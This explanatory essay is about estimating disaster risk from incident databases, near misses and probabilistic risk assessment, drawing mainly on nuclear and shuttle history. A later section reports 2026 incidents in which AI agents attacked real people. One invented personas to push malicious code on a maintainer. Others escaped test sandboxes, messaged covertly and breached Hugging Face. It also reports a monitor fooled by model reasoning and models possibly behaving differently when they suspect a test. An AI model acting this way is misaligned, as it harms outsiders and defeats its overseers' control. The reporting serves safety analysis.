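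The database is still small, but it is growing quickly. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites cases from it numbered as high as 1,375, which roughly indicates the database's size in early 2026. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that recorded incidents rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the count for 2025 had passed the 2024 total by October. Reports of people using AI maliciously, especially for scams and disinformation, have risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of discrimination fell in 2025.

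A rising count could mean that AI is becoming more dangerous, that people are using it more, or that journalists are paying more attention to it. If use doubles and the share of harms that reach the news rises by half, the count triples even though each use is as safe as before. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that the increase partly reflects greater media scrutiny. He also said that journalists cover only some incidents and people submit only some of that coverage. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the editors keep updating the figures for past years, so the trend can change.

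The entries also differ greatly in how many people they involve. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It separately estimated that 0.15 percent had conversations that included signs of suicidal planning or intent. Gomez and colleagues link OpenAI's disclosure to a single entry in the database. Nobody knows how many of these people would have had the same problems without a chatbot, but counting entries would not reveal that so many people might be involved.

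A severity rating for each case would help, if people could agree on the ratings. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which two experts independently read reports of ten incidents and rated each one for ten types of harm. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, their agreement on severity was 0.31, which statisticians conventionally call "fair". Their agreement was higher, at 0.56, when they assigned the incidents to risk levels under EU law.

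The experts then discussed their differences and settled on joint ratings, which the researchers compared with ratings from eight language models. Several models agreed with the joint severity ratings at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. That is encouraging for anyone classifying thousands of reports, but the experts had agreed so little that this is an easy standard to meet. For the EU risk levels, four of the models did worse than chance. New instructions brought the best model up to the experts' level, but the researchers tested those instructions on the same ten incidents they had used to write them.

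The database's ratings are too uncertain to support the kind of extrapolation that researchers have done for wars and terrorism. Estimates for wars can be useful despite large errors because death tolls range so widely. But the severity scale has only five levels, so two experts whose ratings differ by one or two levels may disagree about whether an event belongs in the tail.

### What developers have to report

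Developers can see much that journalists cannot, and some governments now require them to report it. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, normally gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. They also include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) if it harms people, a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

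The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. These are incidents that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or violations of fundamental rights.

Gomez and colleagues point out that nearly all of these duties begin only after harm has occurred. The only clear exception they found in SB 53 is the rule on deception. The gap is serious because a developer might discover that its model had helped someone design a biological weapon but have no way to know what that person did next. By contrast, a country must notify the World Health Organization of a single case of smallpox, even if nobody has died.

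Gomez and colleagues drew up eight criteria of their own and applied them to ten documented cases to see what else such rules might miss. Five cases qualified for international escalation, two for a lower-level alert and three for no action. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as a major cyberattack, but were harder to apply to gradual harms. One image generator, at its peak, produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. No single image was severe enough to trigger the criteria, so the assessors had to consider the images together. Even then, the harm did not reach the fourth of the five severity levels in any one category, and the assessors escalated the case because they judged the harm severe as a whole.

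Ten cases are too few to estimate how many incidents the laws will miss, and the people who wrote the criteria also judged the cases. But the text of the laws shows some of the gaps. SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no rule for adding up many small ones, whereas EU rules require banks to add up computer failures that share a cause. Banks also track their fraud losses and issue an alert when these exceed an agreed level. Gomez and colleagues suggest doing the same for harms that constantly affect a small share of AI users, although regulators would first need developers to define and measure those harms in the same way.

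In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a reporting system modelled on those for medicines and transport. They would require reports only for a narrow class of severe events and invite voluntary reports of lesser harms, because a broad or vague duty could overwhelm regulators with poor information. Regulators would then learn of many harms that never reach the news. If developers also had to disclose how much people use their models, regulators could calculate rates of harm as well as counts.

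## Using near misses and early warning events

Wider reporting would also give analysts more near misses to study. A near miss adds nothing to a death toll, but it can show how a disaster would begin and which safeguards prevented it. Engineers call an event a *precursor* if some of the steps that lead to a disaster occurred. Analysts learn from precursors by asking what else would have had to go wrong and how likely that was.

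### Precursors in nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a programme to do this for reactors after an official review recommended it in 1978. Plants have to report equipment failures and unplanned shutdowns. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), analysts reviewed 165 such reports for 2024, set 141 aside after a first look and studied the other 24. Nine of those qualified as precursors, as did a tenth problem found without a report. A broken safeguard must raise the chance of damage to the reactor core by at least 1 in a million to qualify.

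One of the ten happened on 24 July 2024, when a reactor at the South Texas plant lost its outside electricity supply. The reactor shut down automatically, the emergency diesel generators started, and pumps supplied water to carry away the remaining heat. The NRC treated the loss of power as certain, because it happened, but gave everything that worked its usual probability of failing. It put the chance that the event would have led to core damage at 4 in a million.

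To see how such a figure arises, suppose, with invented numbers, that all the generators fail together 1 time in 2,000, a steam-driven backup pump then fails 1 time in 25, and operators fail to restore power soon enough 1 time in 5. Multiplying these gives 1 in 250,000. A real analysis adds up the probabilities of many such routes to core damage.

Sometimes a safeguard is broken but nothing happens that requires it. At the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, for example, a faulty part left a diesel generator out of order for 96 days. The analyst estimates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage over those 96 days.

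### Adding up the near misses

If $p_i$ is the chance that precursor $i$ would have become an accident, and the precursors come from $R$ reactor-years, an estimate of the accident rate is

$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_i p_i.$$

One method weights each near miss by its chance of becoming an accident, so ten events with a 1 in 10 chance each count as one accident. NRC analysts used this method to estimate that there were between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years from 1969 to 1979. American power reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another case. Even at the lower rate, we would expect about seven cases in that time, and the chance of having none would be about 1 in 900.

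This is partly because plants became safer after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. But the sum can also overstate the risk by counting the same danger more than once. Suppose an accident happens only if two independent safeguards fail together, and each fails once in 100 demands. In 10,000 demands we expect one accident, about 99 failures of the first safeguard alone, and about 99 of the second alone. Each of these single failures had a 1 in 100 chance of becoming an accident, so together they add about two to the sum, which comes to about three instead of one. An analyst can avoid this by counting only failures of the first safeguard, which gives 100 events at 1 in 100 each.

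A few large precursors also account for most of the summed risk. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that analysts evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005, of which 262 had a chance of core damage above 1 in a million. Three exceeded 1 in 10 and together contributed at least 0.3 of an accident, while the 236 below 1 in 1,000 contributed at most 0.15. Similarly, two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 account for about 65 percent of the summed risk. Those 74 were the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began, but one more as serious as the top two would have raised the summed risk by about a third. The number of near misses is therefore a poor measure of danger unless someone also estimates how close each one came to an accident.

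The sum will be too low if the model of the plant omits a way the plant can fail, because the analyst will give too little weight to events that lead toward that failure.

### Davis-Besse, 1977

On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio lost the water supply to one of its steam generators. The cooling water around the core heated up and expanded, and a relief valve opened to let out the pressure. A relay was missing from the valve's control circuit, and the valve stuck open. Derivan's *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, an account by the supervisor on shift, says the event began almost exactly as the Three Mile Island accident did eighteen months later.

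Cooling water escaped for about twenty minutes before the operators closed a second valve in the same pipe. The NRC later classified the event as a precursor and noted that this sequence could have damaged the core only if the operators had failed to close that valve. At Three Mile Island, the operators left the equivalent valve open for more than two hours, and much of the core melted.

Davis-Besse was also running at less than 10 percent of full power, so its core produced far less heat than the one at Three Mile Island, which was close to full power. That was luck, because reactors usually run near full power. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, warned colleagues that the same event at full power could well have damaged the fuel. The Davis-Besse operators had turned off the emergency cooling too early, and Dunn wanted the company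 to give all its customers clearer instructions. It had not done so by the time of the Three Mile Island accident.

This event is easy to pick out now that we know what followed. Analysts evaluated about 1,700 events a year on average between 1969 and 2005, and almost none led to a serious accident. But a ranking by the chance of core damage should have put Davis-Besse near the top, since damage would have required only an ordinary power level and a slower response from the operators.

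### The shuttle's O-rings

Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints of the space shuttle's boosters. After several flights, engineers inspected the recovered boosters and found that the gas had eroded the rings or leaked past them. The forecast for Challenger's last launch was about 31°F (−1°C), and rubber stiffens in the cold, so engineers and managers discussed the weather in a three-hour teleconference the evening before. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching, but the company's managers overruled them.

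The discussion concentrated on the seven flights with damage, out of 23 with usable data. Those seven had launched at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. There is no obvious pattern in these temperatures, because damage occurred in both cool and warm weather. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident printed a graph of these flights above another that also included the flights without damage. The relationship between temperature and damage is much clearer in the second graph.

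| Temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 66°F | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 16 |

All four of the coldest flights had damaged rings, compared with three of the other 19. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest is

$$\frac{7}{23}\times\frac{6}{22}\times\frac{5}{21}\times\frac{4}{20} \approx 0.004,$$

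or about 1 in 250. Someone who looks only at the damaged flights cannot see this, because the evidence that warm launches are safer consists mostly of warm launches where nothing went wrong. A University of Waterloo statistics course uses the case to teach students what can happen when people judge a trend from part of the data.

In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used data available before the Challenger launch to estimate the risk of a catastrophic O-ring failure. They fitted a curve relating O-ring damage to temperature, then estimated how likely the damage was to defeat both the main ring and its backup. At 31°F, they estimated the chance of a catastrophic failure in these joints at 13 percent or more. Waiting until the temperature reached 60°F would have cut it to about 2 percent.

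The 13 percent estimate is less certain than it looks, because no shuttle had flown below 53°F and the estimate extends a curve 22 degrees past the data. It was also made after the failed part was known. But the decision did not depend on the exact figure, because the coldest flights had the worst record and the next launch would be much colder than any of them.

### How people interpret near misses

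NASA knew about the damaged rings and kept flying. Its managers pointed out that gas had eroded at most a third of the way through a ring, and described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so erosion "was not something from which safety can be inferred."

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the *normalization of deviance*. Engineers found damage the design did not allow for, analysed it and decided the risk was acceptable. The next flight returned safely, which seemed to confirm their judgement, so this amount of damage became normal and slightly worse damage no longer seemed alarming. Vaughan found that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's rules, which makes the problem harder to fix than if they had broken them. The same process occurred with the insulating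 foam that fell off the shuttle's fuel tank on most flights, until a piece fatally damaged Columbia in 2003.

Experiments have found similar reactions in people who were under no pressure to keep a flight schedule. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked people to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a storm, knowing the chance of damage. Those who learned that the rover had survived earlier storms were more willing to drive on. The danger felt smaller to them, even though they did not think the stated chance was wrong.

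However, people's response to a near miss depends on what they hear about it. In later experiments about hurricanes, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took fewer precautions after hearing that earlier storms had left a house untouched. The effect disappeared when they heard that a storm had nearly caused serious damage. A report that describes how close the disaster came may therefore be more useful than one that only records a safe outcome.

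### Asking how the past could have been worse

Woo's counterfactual disaster analysis applies the same idea to events for which nobody has an engineering model. The analyst takes a past event, which may have been harmless, and changes one detail at a time, such as the hour, the wind direction or whether a message arrived. The analyst then judges how likely each change was and how much harm would have followed. Psychologists call a thought about how things could have gone worse a *downward counterfactual*. Woo thinks people have too few of them, because after a disaster they wonder how it could have been avoided, and after a lucky escape they tend to move on.

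For example, an informant revealed the 1994 plot against the Eiffel Tower. Woo estimates that the informant had a 10 percent chance of failing. If the hijackers would have succeeded without the warning, the plot counts as a tenth of an attack. Five similar plots would have had a 41 percent chance of producing at least one successful attack.

Such estimates are less reliable than a pump's failure rate, which comes from many tests of similar pumps. Analysts can also imagine a worse version of almost anything, so if they look only for worse outcomes, they will always conclude that the risk is higher than the record suggests. To estimate a rate fairly, one should also ask how past disasters might have been averted. If a successful attack had only a 1 in 10 chance of working, it should count as a tenth of an attack too. Counterfactual analysis is therefore better for identifying possible kinds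 of disaster than for estimating how often they happen.

### Does a near miss mean more danger or less?

After a near miss, some people will say that the system nearly failed and others that it worked. Both can be right, because a near miss is evidence about both the danger and the safeguard. The yearly rate of harm is $\lambda f$, where $\lambda$ is the number of times the danger arises per year and $f$ is the chance that the safeguard fails. A near miss is a reason to raise the estimate of $\lambda$ and lower the estimate of $f$.

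Which effect is larger depends on what people believed beforehand. Suppose an analyst starts with beliefs equivalent to having seen the danger arise once in 100 years and the safeguard fail one of the 10 times it was needed. The analyst therefore expects one disaster per 1,000 years. The next year, the danger arises and the safeguard holds. The estimates become 2 dangers in 101 years and 1 failure in 11 times needed, so the expected rate rises to about 1.8 disasters per 1,000 years.

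If the danger was already known to arise ten times a year, the result is the opposite. After another year in which the safeguard holds all ten times, the estimate of $\lambda$ stays the same, but the estimate of $f$ falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 20, and the expected harm halves. So the first near miss of its kind should usually make people more worried, while a long series of dangers that a safeguard has stopped should reassure them. But if luck rather than the safeguard prevented the harm, as with the low power at Davis-Besse, there is little reason to lower $f$.

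### AI agents that acted outside their tests

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well AI agents, which are models that work through a task by themselves over many steps, could find a hidden piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the ten were among the 43 runs that used its model Claude Mythos 5. The other used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

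In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. Nobody monitored the runs in real time. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

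Nine runs out of 43 is 21 percent, and the usual formula gives a range of about 10 to 36 percent for the true rate under these conditions. The real uncertainty is larger because the runs were not independent: some agents found and used accounts that earlier ones had left behind. The five models that stayed within the test had about nine runs each, so the upper limit on each model's true rate is 28 percent.

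To treat the incident as a precursor, we would need to know how likely the maintainer was to accept the code, and one refusal is very little evidence of that. Laplace's rule, applied to that one refusal, gives a 1 in 3 chance that the next maintainer would be fooled. AISI writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

The model had written in its reasoning that the maintainer was part of the simulation, but this reassuring explanation does not fully account for the attack. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation and edited the model's notes to make it clearer that the maintainer was a real person. Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack every time. When the notes also told it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of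 25 runs. When asked directly, it often answered that the attack would harm a real person.

Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. They also looked at the reasons models gave for not trying.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
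| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

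The two models at the bottom, GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5, both had a rate of zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so a more capable successor that could overcome the obstacles might attack. Opus 5.5 usually reasoned that attacking would be wrong. But the newer Claude models also suspected more often that they were being tested, so they might act differently when they do not suspect a test. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also hard to interpret, because in 89 percent of runs it stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

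### When agents got out

OpenAI had a more serious incident in the same month, while testing models under reduced safeguards in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents found a way out, exchanged messages through a shared software service and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for solutions to their test. This breach had real victims, but it also had precursors.

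An internal team had noticed the messages and some of the forbidden internet access in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. After the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the security team closed one known route and rebuilt the service, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again, and within days they were running code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI now calls the incident a "warning shot". As at Davis-Besse, people had seen the early steps, but those deciding whether to continue did not understand the significance of those steps.

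Anthropic found four incidents in which its own models got into real companies' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left it open. Anthropic at first thought the models had simply believed they were in a simulation. After a closer look, it concluded that their reasoning, especially Mythos 5's, was biased towards whatever let them continue the task.

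The first three incidents involved six runs, which Anthropic found by searching about 141,000 records of tests in which the model might have reached the internet. That is about 1 run in 23,500, compared with 1 in 5 for Mythos 5 in AISI's test. The two counts are based on different definitions, and many of the 141,000 runs probably gave the model no reason to leave the test. Still, the gap is a reason not to apply either rate to ordinary use.

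Some facts support the view that these incidents show containment working. All of them happened in tests with safeguards turned off, and Anthropic found that the filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the safety organisation Apollo Research, calls AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice", although he thinks dedicated monitoring should have been running from the start. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says the incidents shared a lack of monitoring. If he is right, much of the problem is fairly easy to fix.

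But monitoring may fail for the same reason that the model misbehaves. When Anthropic ran one of its newer monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated, so the monitor would have raised no alarm. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards. An analyst who multiplied the chance of an attack by the monitor's usual failure rate would therefore underestimate the risk.

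## Adding up the ways a system can fail

*Probabilistic risk assessment* estimates the chance of an accident by listing the ways a system can fail and combining their probabilities. Analysts use its basic idea when they multiply the failure rates of several safeguards. Engineers use the method for accidents too rare to appear in a harm record. For example, a type of reactor may never have had a meltdown, but its pumps and valves resemble thousands of others whose failure rates engineers know.

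### From a first fault to a disaster

*WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history of the method's first full use on reactors, describes risk in terms of three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Analysts begin with an *initiating event*, such as a burst pipe or a power cut. Suppose a reactor loses its normal cooling once every ten years.

The next step is to draw an *event tree*, which follows events forward in time and branches wherever a safeguard might work or fail. The imaginary reactor has two emergency pumps, either of which can cool the core on its own. If at least one starts, the accident ends. If neither does, the core melts, and the tree branches again depending on whether the containment building keeps the radioactive material inside.

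Analysts estimate the chance of each failure by drawing a *fault tree*, which traces the failure back to its possible causes. Sometimes any one of several causes is enough. A pump may fail to start because its motor fails or because a valve sticks, and if each happens once in 2,000 attempts, the pump fails about once in 1,000. Other failures require several things to go wrong together. The reactor loses all emergency cooling only if both pumps fail. If the pump failures are independent, analysts can multiply the two probabilities and get one in a million.

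These figures come from *component data*, which are records of how often similar parts have failed, and from estimates of how often people make mistakes. Multiplying along the branches of the event tree gives the risk for the whole reactor. The reactor needs its emergency pumps once in ten years and both fail one time in a million, so the core melts about once in 10 million years. If the containment fails in one meltdown out of ten, a large release happens once in 100 million years. Analysts then estimate the harm from each release, which depends on its size, the weather and how many people live nearby.

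### Failures with a shared cause

The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that the pumps fail independently. The same mechanic may have maintained both of them incorrectly, for example. Suppose that 5 percent of each pump's failures have a cause that disables the other pump as well. The chance that both fail is then

$$0.05 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} + \left(0.95 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000}\right)^2 \approx 0.000051,$$

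or about 1 in 20,000 instead of one in a million. The core now melts about once in 200,000 years. Nearly all of the risk comes from the first term, the common-cause failures. If their share is 1 percent, both pumps fail about once in 91,000 attempts, and if it is 10 percent, about once in 10,000. A third identical pump would hardly help, because the shared cause would probably disable that one too. A pump of a different design, with its own power supply and maintenance crew, would help much more.

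The share of common-cause failures is also the hardest number to measure. A plant that tests both pumps every month would see a double failure about once in 1,700 years, so 100 such plants together would see one only about every 17 years.

A dispute among American engineers in the late 1960s over how often a reactor's emergency shutdown system would fail shows how much shared causes of failure can matter. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that the manufacturer General Electric put the odds of an accident in which shutdown failed at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Multiplying the failure rates of independent safeguards easily produces numbers like this. Five safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 times would all fail together once in a thousand trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a government adviser, said that General Electric was using "fake probabilities". E. P. Epler,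 a consultant to the government's safety advisers, estimated that shutdown systems fail about once in 1,000 attempts. Epler's figure allowed for shared causes such as a manufacturing defect, which had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

### Early estimates for reactors

Civil reactors are a good test of the method because analysts published estimates before any large commercial reactor had melted down, so we can compare their estimates with what happened. In the 1950s the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which promoted and regulated nuclear power, could estimate how much harm a severe accident would do but not how likely one was. Its 1957 report, WASH-740, estimated 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage if a reactor lost its cooling water and the emergency cooling and containment both failed.

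To estimate the probability, the AEC polled experts and arrived at about one in a million per reactor-year, but it admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would. Bartel reports that some experts refused to give a number because doing so would suggest that the probability could be estimated.

In 1964 Congress asked for an update. Reactors had become larger, so the worst case was now much worse, at perhaps 45,000 deaths. The AEC hoped that good probability estimates would put this figure in context, and it obtained two. One used sparse operating data and concluded that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow up to two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. The other combined judgement, failure data and diagrams of reactor systems, and put the probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million billion per year. At the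 lower probability, a reactor would run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe, on average, before having an accident.

The two estimates differed by a factor of between 200,000 and 20 trillion, partly because they measured different things. The first was an upper limit based on a short record, and the second came from a model. Bartel writes that the AEC attributed the model's large error to the difficulty of estimating common-cause accidents. The AEC did not publish the update but later had to release it under threat of a lawsuit.

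### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the AEC tried again. Engineers now had fault trees, which Bell Labs had developed ten years earlier for ballistic missiles, as well as better computers and more data. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, led a team of about 60 people, who took three years and spent about $4 million. The result was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. (Congress had by then abolished the AEC and given its regulatory work to the new commission, the NRC.)

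Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Commercial reactors of the types they considered had run for only about 200 reactor-years, without a melt. By the rule of three, that record alone could show only that the risk was probably below 1 in 67 per reactor-year, a limit about 300 times higher than the team's estimate.

The estimate was still much higher than many experts had expected. The team put the chance of a meltdown at 50 times the old figure of one in a million, which Wellock writes that AEC officials had thought the study would confirm. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, rather than the sudden rupture of a large pipe, which had worried regulators most.

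The team then calculated the harm for 140,000 combinations of release, weather and exposed population. They expected most core melts to kill nobody. They estimated the chance of an accident that killed at least ten people soon afterwards at about 1 in 3 million per reactor-year, and the chance of the worst case, with 3,300 such deaths, at about 1 in a billion. According to the executive summary, non-nuclear accidents such as fires and plane crashes were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people than the 100 reactors expected by 1980.

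However, that comparison left out later deaths from cancer. The summary's own table gives about 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, for an accident with a one-in-a-million chance. Thirty years at that rate would mean about 5,000 cases.

The team acknowledged that they could not prove they had included every important accident. They argued that a significant omission was unlikely, because a large release requires the fuel to melt and engineers understood how that could happen. They put the uncertainty in their probabilities at about a factor of five in either direction.

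### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the study so strongly that the NRC appointed seven experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) concluded that the method was sound and that regulators should use it more. But they could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, and they were sure that its uncertainty was "greatly understated".

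They found errors in both directions. The study had probably underestimated common-cause failures, and they were not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as it claimed. But it had also underestimated operators' ability to improvise in an emergency. Nobody knew how to weigh these errors against each other.

A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 illustrated both problems. It burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 electrical cables, including 628 important to safety. Systems that were supposed to back each other up failed together. At the worst point, operators had lost control of all eleven pressure relief valves, and the only pump still adding water was not designed for the job. They repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

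Rasmussen's team later calculated that such a fire had a 1 in 300 chance of melting the core. This calculation included an estimate of how likely the last four valves were to fail earlier than they did. The valves had failed because operators used up the compressed air in their shared tank, but the team treated the failures as random. They used the actual time to failure, five and a half hours, as the average, which gave a 63 percent chance of an earlier failure. Lewis and colleagues compared this to watching a car travel 250 miles on a full tank and concluding that it has a 15 percent chance of travelling 500 miles on the next one.

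One reviewer, the physicist Frank von Hippel, also doubted that the method could show with high confidence that the risk of a core melt was well below the upper limit implied by operating experience. This objection is serious because engineers use the method largely because they cannot learn this from experience.

The industry's Electric Power Research Institute was more optimistic, and its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that Rasmussen's figures were too low by at most a factor of four and were more likely too high. A later paper, *WASH-1400* (1981), reached the same limit by comparing Rasmussen's figures with the record of reactors worldwide, including the US Navy's. By the rule of three, supporting that limit with 95 percent confidence would take about 15,000 reactor-years without a core melt. The world's power reactors had barely accumulated that many reactor-years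 by 2011, so the claim must have relied on a weaker standard or on other assumptions.

In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. The commission's short history, *The Reactor Safety Study*, quotes an official who said the withdrawal "had a chilling effect on the staff".

### Three Mile Island

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, pumps failed in the secondary cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, but an unauthorised maintenance procedure had left the backup pumps unable to supply water. Pressure rose and opened a relief valve, which stuck open, as one had at Davis-Besse, but the control panel indicated that it had closed. As cooling water escaped, the operators were misled by their instruments and turned off pumps the reactor needed, and part of the core melted.

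The accident at Three Mile Island combined a small leak with human error, both of which Rasmussen's team had identified as major sources of risk. The team had also expected most core melts to do little harm outside the plant, and very little radiation reached the public. But they had not foreseen this sequence, in which operators misread an instrument and turned off pumps they needed. The team had studied only two reactors in detail, and neither had the same design as the one at Three Mile Island.

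The study's ranking of dangers was therefore more useful than its total, but regulators had made little use of it. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect the importance of small leaks and human error. The study had also drawn attention to accidents in which a plant loses all its electricity, as Fukushima later did, but the NRC did not introduce a rule on such accidents until 1988.

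The accident was also some evidence that the 1 in 20,000 figure was too low. In 1978, Lewis and colleagues had counted about 300 reactor-years of experience with the largest commercial reactors. At the study's rate, the chance of a core melt in that many reactor-years was only 1.5 percent. But American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another core melt. Over the whole period, the study's rate implies about a 20 percent chance of at least one core melt, so the American record does not contradict it.

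### Comparing predictions with the world record

The worldwide record is less favourable. Sornette and colleagues count three core-damage accidents in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or five if Fukushima's three cores are counted separately. Assessments of individual plants usually put the chance of core damage between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per year. Even the higher rate implies only about one accident over that many reactor-years.

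| Chance of core damage per reactor-year | Expected accidents | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 1.5 | 8 to 19% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 1 to 4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 to 0.15 | 0.02 to 0.05% |

The record is therefore consistent with a rate of 1 in 10,000, but it is strong evidence against a rate of 1 in 100,000 for every past reactor. Counting five accidents would make the gap look larger, but Fukushima's three meltdowns had a common cause. Chernobyl's Soviet reactor also differed greatly in design from those in the American study.

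The mismatch is greater for large releases of radiation. Plant assessments typically put their frequency at no more than 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, which predicts 0.1 to 0.15 releases over the same period. At least two occurred, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, and the chance of two or more at the predicted rate is 1 percent or less. Sornette and colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions from so few events.

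Including smaller events provides more data. One database contains 99 accidents and incidents at nuclear facilities that killed someone or caused more than $50,000 in damage. The losses follow a power law with a tail exponent of about 0.7. Compared with this data, the curve from Rasmussen's study underestimates the frequency of losses above a billion dollars by about a factor of 100.

The true error is probably smaller, because the two curves cover different costs. Rasmussen's team left out damage to the plant and the cost of replacing its electricity, but the database includes property damage at the plant and lost production. Three Mile Island was expensive mainly because it destroyed a reactor, and Rasmussen's estimates would not include that cost. The database also includes several kinds of nuclear facility, and Sornette and colleagues say it is not reliable enough for policy recommendations.

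### How a small error can hide large accidents

Sornette and colleagues suggest that assessments underestimate how easily one failure leads to another. In their model, an accident begins with a small amount of damage and may then continue through a series of steps. At each step it continues with probability $\beta$, and if it does, the added damage is $\Lambda$ times that of the previous step. The chance of reaching at least step $n$ is $\beta^n$, and the damage added there is $\Lambda^n$ times the original damage. When $\Lambda$ is above 1, large losses follow a power law with tail exponent

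$$\frac{|\ln \beta|}{\ln \Lambda}.$$

Fitting the model to the predicted losses gives a $\beta$ of 0.90 and a $\Lambda$ of 1.05, while fitting it to the recorded losses gives 0.95 and 1.10. These small differences raise the chance that an accident reaches step 50 from 0.5 to 7.7 percent, and the damage added at that step from 11 to 117 times the original. The tail exponent falls from about 2.2 to 0.54, so losses ten times as large are about 145 times as rare under the first fit but only about 3.5 times as rare under the second.

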